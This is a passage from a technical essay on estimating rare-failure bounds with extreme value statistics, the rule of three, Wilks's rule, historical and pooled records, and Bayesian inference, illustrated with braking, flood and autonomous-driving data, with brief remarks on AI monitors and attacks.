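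Developers still must do much of the work, because they have the data and know how their systems fail. A public body could set the tolerable rate of harm in units outsiders can understand, such as deaths per billion hours or serious data leaks per year. The developer would then convert that rate into a breach probability, find the matching bound, and publish its estimates of exposure and of the harm a breach does. If the resulting system is too cautious to be useful, the public body can relax the target openly. Otherwise, a developer could loosen the bound by quietly assuming a thinner tail, without anyone else's agreement.

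## Estimating the tail with extreme value statistics

Developers should estimate the tail from data as far as possible, but counting breaches is rarely enough. A company would need records of tens of millions of encounters to confirm by counting that cars ahead brake harder than some level only once in 10 million encounters. Extreme value statistics can estimate such levels from shorter records. It fits a curve to only the largest observations and extends the curve beyond them. The curve comes from a small family that mathematicians have shown to be the only possible limiting distributions under certain conditions. Civil engineers were among the first to use the method, in the 1950s, because they had to build for forces greater than any they had measured.

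### Why a curve fitted to ordinary behavior misleads

Suppose an engineer records how hard the car ahead brakes in each of many encounters. The values average 2 m/s², with a standard deviation of 1.2 m/s². She could describe them with a normal distribution or a logistic distribution, which looks much the same on a chart.

| Car ahead brakes harder than | Normal curve | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
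| 3.2 m/s² | 16% of encounters | 14% of encounters |
| 4.4 m/s² | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| 8 m/s² | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 8,700 |

The curves are nearly the same for everyday driving but differ by a factor of 400 at 8 m/s². Nearly all the observations lie in the middle of the distribution, so a slightly better fit there can determine which curve the engineer picks, and therefore her estimate for the tail.

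Small errors in estimating the tail also grow with exposure. Coles (2001), in *An Introduction to Statistical Modeling of Extreme Values*, notes that if one value stays at or below $z$ with probability $F(z)$, then $n$ independent values all do so with probability $F(z)^n$. Suppose the true $F(z)$ is 0.9999 and the engineer estimates 0.99999. Over 10,000 encounters, she would expect a 90 percent chance of no breach, but the real chance is 37 percent. Coles therefore models only the extremes instead of estimating the whole distribution.

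### The largest value in a block

The older approach divides the record into equal blocks, such as years, and keeps only the largest value from each. Let $X_1, \dots, X_n$ be independent values from the same distribution, and let $M_n$ be the largest of them. As the block gets longer, $M_n$ drifts upward, so mathematicians subtract a number $b_n$ and divide by a positive number $a_n$ to hold it steady. The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem concerns what happens to the rescaled maximum as $n$ grows. If

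$$P\left(\frac{M_n - b_n}{a_n} \le z\right) \to G(z)$$

and $G$ does not collapse to a single point, then $G$ must belong to the generalized extreme value (GEV) family,

$$G(z) = \exp\left\{-\left[1 + \xi\,\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}\right]^{-1/\xi}\right\},$$

for values of $z$ that make the square bracket positive. Here

- $\mu$ is the location, which shifts the curve left or right;
- $\sigma$ is the scale, which stretches it;
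- $\xi$ is the *shape parameter*, which determines the type of tail.

When $\xi = 0$, the formula becomes $\exp\{-\exp[-(z-\mu)/\sigma]\}$, the Gumbel distribution.

The theorem does for maxima what the central limit theorem does for averages. An engineer doesn't need to know the distribution of individual values, because the maxima of long blocks will approximately follow a GEV curve if, after shifting and rescaling, they have a non-degenerate limiting distribution. The largest value in ten years is also the largest of ten yearly maxima, so if yearly maxima follow the limiting curve, ten-year maxima must follow a curve of the same form, with only the location and scale changed. Only GEV curves have this property, so the limit must be one of them. Coles traces the result to Fisher and Tippett in 1928 and credits Gnedenko with completing the argument in 1943.

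Keeping only the most extreme value from each block wastes data. The second-worst storm of one year may be more severe than the worst storm of another, but it is left out of the analysis.

### Values above a threshold

Engineers with a full record can instead keep every value above a high threshold. The mathematics of this method began with De Haan (1971), who asked in *Weak Limits of Residual Life Times* how much longer a light bulb will last once it has burned for $t$ hours, and what form the answer takes as $t$ becomes very large. He noted that the same question arises for heat waves and storms, where only the large values matter. His report covered tails with no upper limit. De Haan and Balkema (1974), in *Residual life time at great age*, and Pickands (1975), in *Statistical Inference Using Extreme Order Statistics*, established the general result, and Pickands developed a method from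 it for estimating the probability of very large future observations. He noted that the condition it requires holds for all common continuous distributions.

Let $u$ be the threshold and let $y$ be the excess, the amount by which a value $X$ goes above it. The Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem states that if block maxima have a GEV limit, then for a high enough threshold

$$P(X - u \le y \mid X > u) \approx 1 - \left(1 + \frac{\xi y}{\sigma_u}\right)^{-1/\xi}.$$

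This is the generalized Pareto distribution. When $\xi = 0$ it becomes the exponential distribution, $1 - e^{-y/\sigma_u}$. The shape parameter $\xi$ is the same as in the GEV distribution of the maxima. Raising the threshold from $u$ to $v$ changes the scale from $\sigma_u$ to $\sigma_v = \sigma_u + \xi(v-u)$ but does not change the shape.

The theorem does not cover some counts. Suppose that after each refusal by a chatbot, one in ten of the people still trying give up. The share who try more than a given number of times then drops by a tenth at every whole number. De Haan proved that a distribution with an exponential limit cannot have drops of that proportion indefinitely far into its tail. The theorem therefore does not justify using the curve for such counts, though the curve may still be a useful approximation if the steps between possible values are small compared with the spread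 of the data.

### What the shape parameter means

If the shape parameter is negative, the tail ends at a maximum, $u - \sigma_u/\xi$. If it is zero, the tail has no maximum and the exceedance probability falls exponentially. If it is positive, the tail is heavy and the exceedance probability falls only as a power of the level. The difference is easiest to see in how much the return level rises each time the return period grows tenfold.

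| Shape | Upper limit | Effect of each tenfold increase in return period | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | Yes | Adds less each time | Winter cold at Wooster, Ohio: estimates of −0.29 to −0.41 |
| Zero | No | Adds the same amount, 2.3 times the scale | Van Dantzig's formula for Hook of Holland |
| Positive | No | Adds more each time | Coles's daily rainfall series: estimate of 0.18 |

Van Dantzig's formula has a shape of zero, because every extra 75 cm of height made a flood ten times rarer. The heavier tail from the earlier comparison, in which the probability fell with the fourth power of height, has a shape of 0.25. If the shape is 1 or more, the average excess is infinite, so a calculation that balances cost against the average harm of a breach may have no answer if harm grows in proportion to the excess.

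In early applications, engineers usually chose one of the three types of tail in advance and treated that choice as certain. Coles recommends estimating $\xi$ from the data, so that the result reflects uncertainty about the type of tail. A designer who assumes an exponential tail, as one method of forecasting rare language model failures does, should therefore explain why $\xi = 0$ is reasonable.

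### Choosing the threshold

The theorem holds for a "high enough" threshold but doesn't specify a value. If the threshold is too low, ordinary events enter the fit and pull the curve away from the tail's shape. If it is too high, so few events remain that the estimates depend heavily on chance. Analysts usually choose the lowest threshold at which the generalized Pareto distribution still looks like a reasonable approximation.

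Engineers traditionally choose the threshold using two plots. Above a suitable threshold, the average excess should rise or fall in a straight line as the threshold increases, provided the shape is below 1. The estimated shape should also stay roughly constant when the curve is refitted at higher thresholds. Coles applied both plots to 17,531 days of rainfall. The plot of average excesses curved up to about 30 mm, was fairly straight up to 60 mm, and then dropped sharply. He chose 30 mm, which left 152 days. Only six days had more than 60 mm of rain, too few to conclude that the tail started there.

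*Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis* (Belzile and Davison, 2026) reviews more than 40 procedures for making this choice. It illustrates them with summer rainfall in Padua from 1878 to 2016, which included 3,311 days with more than 2 mm. The procedures disagreed widely. Several selected the lowest available threshold, 13.6 mm, which kept 663 days, while another selected 47.6 mm, which kept 54. The plot of average excesses seemed to settle only near 50 mm, but a rule designed to automate reading that plot selected 13.6 mm.

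This disagreement mattered little when Belzile and Davison fitted the generalized Pareto distribution by maximum likelihood, because the estimated 100-year rainfall stayed roughly constant across thresholds even though the estimated shape varied. With Hill's estimator, a popular alternative that can only produce positive shapes, the 100-year rainfall climbed steadily as they included more days. An engineer can run the same check by computing the return level at many thresholds and publishing all the results. If the level varies widely, reporting one estimate with one interval understates the uncertainty.

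Belzile and Davison suggest keeping at least about 20 exceedances. They also warn against always using a fixed share of the data, such as the top 5 percent. As a record grows, the number of exceedances should grow but their share should shrink, so that the fit moves further into the tail. Records with too few exceedances need methods that also use outside knowledge or similar data.

### Separating clustered events

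Extremes often occur in clusters. When a lorry sheds its load on a motorway, a dozen drivers may brake hard within a minute. If each had an automated car behind it, those cars would record a dozen exceedances with one cause. An analysis that treats these exceedances as independent overestimates how much information the data contain, so its uncertainty intervals will be too narrow.

The most common remedy is to group exceedances into clusters and keep only the largest value from each. The engineer chooses a number $r$ and ends a cluster once $r$ values in a row have fallen below the threshold. Setting $r$ too small counts one event as several, while setting it too large merges separate events and leaves less data.

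Coles tried this on five winters of daily minimum temperatures at Wooster, reversing the sign so that extreme cold became a large value. With a threshold of 10°F, ending a cold spell after two milder days ($r = 2$) gave 31 clusters, and waiting for four ($r = 4$) gave 20. The estimated 100-year low was −27.7°F with $r = 2$ and −26.6°F with $r = 4$. Both estimates had standard errors (the typical error due to chance) of at least 12 degrees, so the difference due to the choice of $r$ was small by comparison.

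Dividing the number of clusters by the number of exceedances gives an estimate of the *extremal index*, $\theta$. A value of 1 means extremes do not cluster in the limit, and a value of 0.5 means they come in pairs on average. At Wooster, the estimate fell from 0.42 to 0.27 when $r$ rose from two to four. An operator who wants to know how many breaches to expect at once should therefore try several values of $r$, even if the return level barely changes.

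### Fitting and checking the curve

Next the engineer estimates the scale and shape, usually by maximum likelihood. This means choosing the values that would have made the observed excesses most probable. For $k$ independent excesses $y_1, \dots, y_k$, she maximizes

$$\ell(\sigma_u, \xi) = -k\ln\sigma_u - \left(1 + \frac{1}{\xi}\right)\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ln\left(1 + \frac{\xi y_i}{\sigma_u}\right).$$

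A computer does this numerically. The usual error estimates are valid as long as the shape is above −0.5, which covers most applications. Drees, Ferreira and de Haan proved that in large samples the estimated shape is approximately normally distributed. Its standard error is roughly $(1+\xi)/\sqrt{k}$, so halving it takes four times as many exceedances. For Coles's 152 wet days and estimated shape of 0.184, this formula gives 0.096, close to the 0.101 he calculated from the data.

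To check the fit, the engineer sorts the excesses and plots them against the values the fitted curve predicts at each rank. The points should lie close to a straight line. If the largest ones bend away from it, the curve does not fit the extremes in the record and is unreliable beyond them. Even if all the points lie close to the line, the plot cannot confirm the curve at levels where there are no observations.

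### The return level and its interval

Let $\zeta_u$ be the probability that a single observation exceeds the threshold, which the engineer estimates as the share of observations above it. The chance of exceeding a higher level $x$ is then $\zeta_u$ times the chance of going on from $u$ to $x$. To find the level $x_m$ with a return period of $m$ observations, she sets this product equal to $1/m$:

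$$\zeta_u\left(1 + \xi\,\frac{x_m - u}{\sigma_u}\right)^{-1/\xi} = \frac{1}{m}.$$

Solving for the level gives

$$x_m = u + \frac{\sigma_u}{\xi}\left[(m\zeta_u)^{\xi} - 1\right], \qquad \text{or} \qquad x_m = u + \sigma_u\ln(m\zeta_u) \text{ when } \xi = 0.$$

If she fitted the curve to the largest value in each cluster, she replaces $\zeta_u$ with $\theta\zeta_u$, and the return period then refers to clusters instead of single exceedances.

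For Coles's rainfall data, the estimated 100-year level was 106.3 mm. The quickest 95 percent interval, about two standard errors either side of the estimate, was 65.6 to 147.0 mm. But rainfall had exceeded 65.6 mm six times in the 48-year record, so 65.6 mm can hardly be the 100-year level. Coles then calculated the interval from the profile likelihood, which gave 81.6 to 185.7 mm.

A profile likelihood tests candidate return levels one at a time. For each candidate, the engineer finds the best-fitting curve with exactly that return level. She keeps the candidate if that curve's log-likelihood $\ell$ is no more than 1.92 below the overall maximum. The resulting interval usually extends further above the best estimate than below it. A low candidate conflicts with large values already in the record, while a high candidate requires only a slightly heavier tail, which would show up mostly in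 events that have not yet happened. The return-level formula adds to the asymmetry because a small increase in $\xi$ raises a distant return level by much more than an equal decrease lowers it.

In Coles's example, the lopsided interval runs from 25 mm below the estimate to 79 mm above it. A designer who sets a bound at the estimate ignores the larger risk that the true level is higher. Even this interval leaves out some uncertainty, since it is calculated as if the curve itself were correct. Coles advises treating such measures as lower bounds on the true uncertainty.

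### A worked example with hard braking

Suppose that cars ahead brake harder than 6 m/s² once in 1,000 encounters and that the fitted scale is 0.8 m/s². The designers want a bound that cars ahead exceed once in 10 million encounters. Then $m\zeta_u$ = 10,000,000 / 1,000 = 10,000. With a shape of −0.2, the return level is

$$6 + \frac{0.8}{-0.2}\left(10{,}000^{-0.2} - 1\right) = 6 + 4\,(1 - 0.158) \approx 9.4 \text{ m/s}^2.$$

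With a shape parameter of zero, the level is $6 + 0.8\ln 10{,}000 \approx 13.4$ m/s². The table also gives the levels in m/s² for shorter return periods. All inputs are invented.

| Return period in encounters | Shape −0.2 | Shape 0 | Shape 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 7.5 | 7.8 | 8.1 |
| 100,000 | 8.4 | 9.7 | 10.7 |
| 1 million | 9.0 | 11.5 | 14.0 |
| 10 million | 9.4 | 13.4 | 18.1 |

The three curves differ by at most 0.6 m/s² at a return period of 10,000 encounters, but by almost 9 m/s² at 10 million. For the two cars at 30 m/s in the earlier example, the required gap would be about 87 m under the lightest tail and 110 m under the heaviest.

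A record of 25,000 encounters is too small to determine which shape is right, because it would contain only about 25 exceedances. If the estimated shape were −0.2, its standard error would be about 0.16, so all three shapes would lie within two standard errors of the estimate. With 100,000 encounters, the standard error would fall to 0.08, which is small enough to make a shape of zero doubtful. Distinguishing 0 from 0.1 with the same confidence would take at least 400,000 encounters.

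Physics gives a better bound here than the data. On a level road, the braking force from a car's tires cannot exceed the car's weight times the coefficient of friction between rubber and road, so its deceleration cannot exceed that coefficient times 9.8 m/s². Braking at 13.4 m/s² would need a coefficient of about 1.4, and 18.1 m/s² would need more than 1.8. Ordinary tires on dry asphalt have a coefficient of roughly 1, in line with the limit of 1 g that Koopman and colleagues cited for most cars. Racing cars can brake harder because they have very soft tires and wings that press them onto the track. Ordinary braking therefore cannot reach 13.4 or 18.1 m/s², even though a curve with either shape might fit the available data well.

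A shape of −0.2 implies a maximum of 6 + 0.8/0.2 = 10 m/s², which is plausible for tire grip. The designers could also start from a physical maximum. If they keep the scale at 0.8 and set the maximum at 12 m/s², to allow for owners who fit better tires, the shape becomes −0.13 and the return level is 10.2 m/s². Moving the maximum between 10 and 12 m/s² changes the return level by less than 1 m/s². An approximate physical limit therefore improves the estimate more in this case than hundreds of thousands of extra encounters would.

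### What happens when the assumptions fail

The estimate assumes that the observations come from similar conditions, that extremes far apart in time are nearly independent, that the process is stationary, and that the threshold is high enough for the limiting curve to apply. Real records usually violate at least one of these assumptions.

A mixture of conditions is dangerous when the rarest kind of event is also the most extreme. Tire grip limits how hard a car can brake, but a car that hits a stationary truck stops much faster. Suppose this happens to the car ahead once in a million encounters. A record of 100,000 encounters would have a 90 percent chance of containing no such crash. In that case, no statistical check on the braking data could reveal the risk, and the engineer would calculate a return level of 9.4 m/s² as before. Over the next 10 million encounters, there would be, on average,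 one breach from hard braking and ten from crashes.

Coles concedes that extrapolation assumes the process producing the extremes is "sufficiently smooth" for behavior at observed levels to carry over to higher ones. He argues that engineers have to extrapolate anyway and that no more credible method exists. That is a good reason to prefer extreme value statistics to an arbitrary curve, but it does not help with a mechanism missing from the data. Designers have to list such mechanisms separately and either estimate how often each occurs or state that the bound excludes it.

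Dependence between neighboring observations does less harm. Block maxima still follow a GEV curve if the dependence fades with time, though the approximation gets worse because a block of $n$ observations effectively contains only $\theta n$ independent ones. Clustering also leaves longer stretches without a breach. With an extremal index of $\theta = 0.5$, the chance of getting through one return period without a breach is about 61 percent, compared with 37 percent for independent encounters. Grouping nearby events cannot remove dependence that does not fade. For example, a software update that changes how a whole model line of cars brakes affects every later encounter with those cars.

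A bound can quickly become obsolete if the process is not stationary. Suppose better brakes raise the scale in the braking example from 0.8 to 0.9 m/s², with the threshold probability and the shape of −0.2 unchanged. Cars ahead would then brake harder than the old bound of 9.4 m/s² about once in a million encounters instead of once in 10 million. Coles considers it misleading to describe a 1,000-year level as one that the sea will exceed once in the next 1,000 years. He prefers to describe it as a level with a low probability of being exceeded in a given year "under current conditions".

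A threshold can also be too low even when it looks high. Values from a normal distribution have a limiting shape of zero, but they approach it so slowly that, as Belzile and Davison note, fitted shapes are negative for all practical purposes. At a threshold that one value in 1,000 exceeds, the matching shape is about −0.08. The curve then implies a maximum of 6.7 standard deviations above the mean, although the normal distribution has no maximum. For a return period of 10 million, the curve gives a level of 5.0 standard deviations, but values from the true distribution exceed that level about once in 3.6 million. An error of that size may be acceptable, but treating the false maximum as a physical limit would not be. Designers should accept an upper limit only when they can explain its cause, as they can with tire grip.

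### Letting the tail depend on conditions

Engineers can deal with some changes in conditions by making the parameters depend on *covariates*, which are measured quantities such as the weather, the time of day or the speed of traffic. For a covariate $x$, they might write the scale as

$$\sigma_u(x) = \exp(\beta_0 + \beta_1 x),$$

where the exponential keeps the scale positive. If $x$ is 1 on a wet road and 0 on a dry one, $\beta_1$ measures how much the scale differs between them. Maximum likelihood estimates both coefficients together with the shape. To decide whether the covariate is worth including, the engineer compares the log-likelihood with and without it. By the usual 5 percent standard, one extra coefficient has to raise the maximum by more than 1.92.

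Coles describes the same approach for annual maximum sea levels at Fremantle, Western Australia. These levels appeared to rise over the years and to be higher when an index of Pacific air pressure was high. He suggests a GEV distribution whose location parameter changes with time or with the index. He advises against making the shape parameter a smooth function of time, because even a constant shape is hard to estimate precisely. For seasonal data, he suggests separate parameters for each season, and possibly separate thresholds.

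The threshold can also vary in traffic studies. *Bayesian hierarchical non-stationary hybrid modeling for threshold estimation in peak over threshold* (2025) compared a fixed threshold for each road intersection with one that depended on covariates, and found that the varying threshold was generally lower. A lower threshold leaves more events for the fit, which helps if those events belong to the tail under the conditions in which they occurred.

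Designers can use covariates to estimate the separate worst cases that Koopman and colleagues proposed for different driving conditions. If they want a single bound instead, they have to average the exceedance probabilities for each condition, weighted by exposure. The result changes when the car spends more time in the conditions with the heaviest tail, even if no driver behaves differently.

Covariates are only a partial remedy. Each added coefficient must be estimated from the same few extreme observations, and a trend fitted to past years may not continue. To calculate a future return level, the engineer also needs future values of the covariate, which may be as hard to predict as the extremes. She can include only influences she knows about and has measured. She can estimate the effect of road wetness because it varied in past records, but those records contain no data on attack methods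 that nobody has invented yet.

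## What can be learned from few or no extreme observations

Fitting a tail takes about 20 exceedances or more, and the designers of a new system often have none. They can still calculate an upper limit on the breach rate without assuming any tail shape. But showing this way that the rate is below a target such as one breach in 10 million encounters takes more trials than most developers can run. They then have to use other information, such as old records, data from similar systems or expert opinion, and using each kind depends on an assumption that may be false.

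### The rule of three

Suppose a car has had $n$ independent encounters without a breach. If the breach probability is $p$ per encounter, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. The designers can reject any value of $p$ that makes this chance smaller than 5 percent. The largest value they cannot reject satisfies $(1-p)^n = 0.05$, which gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

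If an event never occurs in n independent encounters, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on its rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 1,000 encounters without the event, the limit is about 3 in 1,000. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 10 million takes about 30 million encounters without the event, or 600 days for a fleet of 1,000 cars with 50 encounters a day each.

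One breach raises the limit to about $4.7/n$ and two raise it to $6.3/n$, so supporting the same claim takes 47 or 63 million encounters. The designers have to fix the length of the test in advance. If they keep extending it after each breach until the limit is low enough, a system whose true breach rate is above the claimed limit has more than a 5 percent chance of passing.

The 95 percent is the chance that the test rejects a system whose breach rate is exactly at the limit, not the chance that a system which passed is good. Suppose nine out of ten systems that developers submit have a breach rate exactly at the limit, while the tenth never has a breach. Five percent of the bad systems pass by luck, along with all the good ones, so about 31 percent of the systems that pass are bad. To say how likely a particular system is to be good, the designers need some idea of how common good systems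 are among those submitted.

The rule also treats past encounters as a random sample of the same population as future ones. A bound based on thirty million encounters in one dry summer applies only to dry summers. Attackers do not choose their queries at random, because anyone who finds a method that works will repeat it. A million ordinary queries without a breach therefore put no limit on the success rate of the next attack.

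### Wilks's rule and the next record

Designers often want a level instead of a rate, and the obvious choice is the largest value they have seen. The statistician Samuel Wilks worked out in the 1940s how many samples this takes. The largest of $n$ independent values falls short of the 95 percent quantile only if all $n$ values do, which has a probability of $0.95^n$. For this to be at most 5 percent,

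$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.95} = 58.4.$$

The largest of 59 random samples is, with 95 percent confidence, at least as high as 95 percent of all cases. Nuclear engineers use this rule with computer models of reactor accidents. They run the model 59 times with randomly chosen inputs and take the highest fuel temperature as their bound. To avoid depending on a single extreme run, they can take the second highest temperature from 93 runs.

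Wilks's rule is the rule of three in another form, since 3 divided by 5 percent is 60. Covering all but one in 10 million encounters again takes 30 million samples.

The largest past value also does not stay the largest for long. Take $n$ past encounters and $m$ future ones under the same conditions, and assume no ties. The hardest braking among all $n + m$ is equally likely to fall in any of them, so

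$$P(\text{a new record within } m \text{ encounters}) = \frac{m}{n+m}.$$

If the designers set the bound at the hardest braking in 1,000 encounters, the chance of a breach in the next 9,000 is 90 percent. If a fleet has 50,000 encounters a day and its bound is the hardest braking in 100,000 earlier encounters, the chance of a breach is one in three on the first day and 94 percent within 30 days. These probabilities do not depend on the shape of the tail, because the calculation uses only the order of the values. For the same reason, it does not show whether the first breach will exceed the bound by 0.1 m/s² or by 5 m/s².

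To keep the chance of a breach to 10 percent, designers need a record nine times as long as the period they want to cover. For a model version that will be in service for three months, they need 27 months of data at the same rate of use.

### Why testing alone falls short

Safety engineers met this problem when computers took over critical functions in aircraft. Civil aviation rules called for less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what an observer with no prior opinion could conclude from a long test without any failure. If the failure rate is constant but unknown, the chance of getting through another $t$ hours after $t_0$ clean ones is

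$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}.$$

The record formula also applies with hours in place of encounters. A system that has completed a test without a failure has only a 50% chance of running for the same length of time again without one. A 50% chance of a billion failure-free hours would therefore require a failure-free test of a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

Fixing faults as they appear improves a program, but with diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini examined failure data from a command and control system. After 40 failures, total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure. After 130 failures, it was 70 times the updated estimate. The faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so the remaining faults take longer and longer to find, and fixing them improves the program less.

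Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, considered testing many copies at once. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a 10-hour flight runs for 10 billion hours on average before it fails. With 10,000 copies running day and night, the first failure would come after 114 years on average.

They also considered having separate teams write three versions of a program and letting the versions vote. If each version fails once in a million executions and the failures are independent, two will fail together about three times in a trillion executions. At one execution per second, that is roughly one system failure per 100 million hours. Without independence, the hourly chance of failure could be as high as 1 in 100. Confirming that the versions are independent enough would take as much testing as confirming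 the whole system's reliability.

Littlewood and Strigini give a reason to expect failures of different software versions to be dependent. Some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails on an input, the next is more likely to fail on it too, even if the teams worked separately. Two language models that monitor the same agent may likewise miss the same well-disguised command. Designers should not multiply the models' miss rates without testing them as a pair.

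Software can be extremely reliable, but nobody can know that it is before years of use. So UK nuclear guidelines of the time never credited safety software with a failure probability lower than 1 in 10,000 each time it had to act. A similar rule for runtime monitors would stop developers from assuming that the risk of harm without a breach is negligible.

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far automated cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. US drivers had 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, a developer would need 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that its cars' fatality rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

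| Claim, with 95 percent confidence | Fatalities | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than that of human drivers, after a test with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Estimate of the cars' own rate to within 20 percent, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate below the human one, if it is really 20 percent lower (80 percent chance of success) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

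Fleets have since become much larger. By September 2026, Waymo had driven 271 million miles without a human driver (Loupia 2026, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*). That is close to the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, but the calculation requires that nobody died and that the system stayed the same, and Waymo's total combines many software releases. Waymo's published comparison also counts deaths together with serious injuries. Over the first 170.7 million miles, its cars had 92 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had on the same roads. Developers can therefore test common outcomes by driving, as Kalra and Paddock expected. But Waymo collected most of this evidence while carrying paying passengers, and Kalra and Paddock had asked what a developer could show before release.

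### Old records and similar sites

Flood engineers often have only a few decades of gauge records, plus chronicles, marks on bridges and newspaper reports of earlier floods. Bulletin 17C, the US federal guideline on flood frequency, shows how to combine these sources. For each past period, the analyst estimates a perception threshold, the smallest flood that people would have recorded. The analyst enters years with no recorded flood as "below the threshold" instead of missing. When the analyst fits the flood-frequency curve, these years count as evidence that large floods are rare.

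For example, suppose a river has risen above a mark on a bridge once in 40 years of measurements, and town records show that it also did so once in the previous 160 years. The estimated yearly chance then falls from 1 in 40 to 1 in 100. Old records can also raise an estimate. Before the disaster of 2021, the official flood maps of Germany's Ahr valley left out large historical floods.

A car company can do the same if it deletes most driving data but saves every case in which the car ahead braked harder than 8 m/s². The deleted encounters still count as ones in which the car ahead braked no harder than that. The method assumes that a person or device would have recorded every event above the threshold, since a gap in the records looks the same as a period without such events. It also assumes that conditions then were similar to conditions now.

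Another way to get more data is to pool similar places. Engineers divide each river's yearly floods by that river's average, fit one curve to the ratios from all the rivers, and multiply that curve by the average for the river they care about. In the braking example, 25 exceedances from one city gave a shape parameter with a standard error of 0.16. Pooling ten similar cities with 25 exceedances each would reduce the standard error to about 0.05.

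Pooling records from several places assumes that the places differ only in scale. If one city has icy winters and the others do not, the pooled curve's tail will be too light for that city and too heavy for the rest. The places must also be reasonably independent. Twenty rivers that flood in the same storms provide much less information than twenty rivers far apart, and twenty services built on one language model likewise provide much less than twenty built on different models.

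Pooling whole products is harder still. Littlewood and Strigini note that, besides the sample being small, the new product may not belong to the same population as the old ones, and no one has a convincing measure of how similar two programs are. Even if the products were perfectly similar, a good record would be weak evidence. If all $n$ earlier products met their target, and the observer began with no opinion, the chance that the next one will meet its target is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. After ten successes out of ten, the new product still has an 8 percent chance of missing its target.

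### Near misses and physical limits

Near misses are far more common than accidents, so traffic researchers use them to estimate crash rates. The method assumes that an accident is a more extreme version of a near miss. It fails when accidents and near misses have different causes. A driver who falls asleep may hit the car ahead without ever having braked hard, so records of hard braking can't be used to predict the crash.

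Software failures are especially hard to predict from near misses. Littlewood and Strigini observe that programs fail on particular combinations of inputs, whereas a beam fails when its load becomes too great. A monitor that scores each command for danger may give a harmful command a very low score, and designers who study only the commands that scored just below the blocking threshold would never see it.

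Physical limits, such as tire grip in the braking example, can set a bound without any observations of extremes, provided the limit applies to every way the event can happen. Tire grip does not limit how quickly the car ahead stops if it hits a stationary truck, and a cap on each account does not limit an attacker who opens more accounts.

### Adding a prior

A Bayesian analyst starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution that expresses her beliefs about the unknown failure rate before the test. Bayes' theorem combines the prior with the test results to give an updated distribution, the *posterior*. Littlewood and Strigini use a gamma distribution with parameters $a$ and $b$ as the prior. After $t_0$ hours with $x$ failures, the posterior is also a gamma distribution, with parameters $a + x$ and $b + t_0$, so the prior works much like extra test data.

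The arithmetic is simplest when $a = 1$ and there have been no failures. The 95 percent upper limit on the rate is then

$$\frac{3}{b + t_0}.$$

Suppose a new car model has had 1 million encounters without a breach. The rule of three gives a limit of 3 per million. The company's previous model had 2 million encounters, also without a breach. If the designers count all of these in the prior, $b$ is 2 million and the limit falls to 1 per million. If they count each old encounter as half a new one, $b$ is 1 million and the limit is 1.5 per million.

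The lower limit is only as reliable as the comparison between the two models. If the new model's true rate is 2 breaches per million encounters, it has a 14 percent chance of completing its million encounters without a breach, in which case the designers would announce a limit of 1 per million, half the true rate. With the rule of three alone, the chance of announcing too low a limit is at most about 5 percent.

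For very demanding targets, a failure-free test adds little to the prior, so an observer who trusts the system afterward must have more or less trusted it beforehand. Littlewood and Strigini calculated what prior an observer would need to conclude, after 1,000 hours without failure, that a system has a 50 percent chance of lasting a million hours. One prior that leads to this conclusion gives the system a 46 percent chance of lasting that long before any testing.

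### Conservative Bayesian inference

A full prior assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and few people have opinions that detailed. When the data contain no failures, the details they make up can determine the result. Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less from the assessor, for example only a statement that she is 90 percent confident that the design goal has been met. The reported result is the least favorable one among all priors consistent with that statement.

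Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied this to Kalra and Paddock's problem. Let $\theta$ be the assessor's confidence that the fatality rate is no higher than the goal $\epsilon$, and let $p$ be the higher rate that she wants to rule out. When there have been no deaths, the least favorable prior puts a probability of $\theta$ on a rate of exactly $\epsilon$ and the rest on a rate just above $p$, where a bad car is hardest to tell from a good one. Each mile without a death multiplies the odds that the car is good by about $e^{p-\epsilon}$. To reach a confidence of $c$, the car needs

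$$n \approx \frac{1}{p-\epsilon}\,\ln\frac{c\,(1-\theta)}{(1-c)\,\theta}$$

miles without a death.

Zhao and colleagues set $p$ at the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and the goal at a hundredth of that. An assessor who is 90 percent confident that the goal has been met starts with odds of 9 to 1. To reach 95 percent confidence, she needs odds of 19 to 1, roughly double, which takes 69 million miles instead of the 275 million in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. An assessor who is only 10 percent confident has to multiply the odds by 171, which takes 476 million miles. This exceeds Kalra and Paddock's figure because the method makes the worst-case assumption that the remaining 90 percent of the probability lies just above $p$.

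The method protects against unsupported detail in the prior, but not against misplaced confidence. If the 90 percent confidence is unjustified, so is the figure of 69 million miles. No amount of driving without a death can support a claim of a rate below the goal, because the assessor has stated no belief about lower rates. The method also requires many more miles once deaths occur. Showing a rate 20 percent below the human one after 43 deaths takes 79 billion miles, compared with about 6 billion using standard priors.

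Small doubts about a new software version can also have a large effect. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, and the assessor had been 90 percent confident that it met its goal.

| Confidence that the new version is no worse than the old | Further miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 100 percent | 0 |
| 99 percent | 19 million |
| 80 percent | 170 million |

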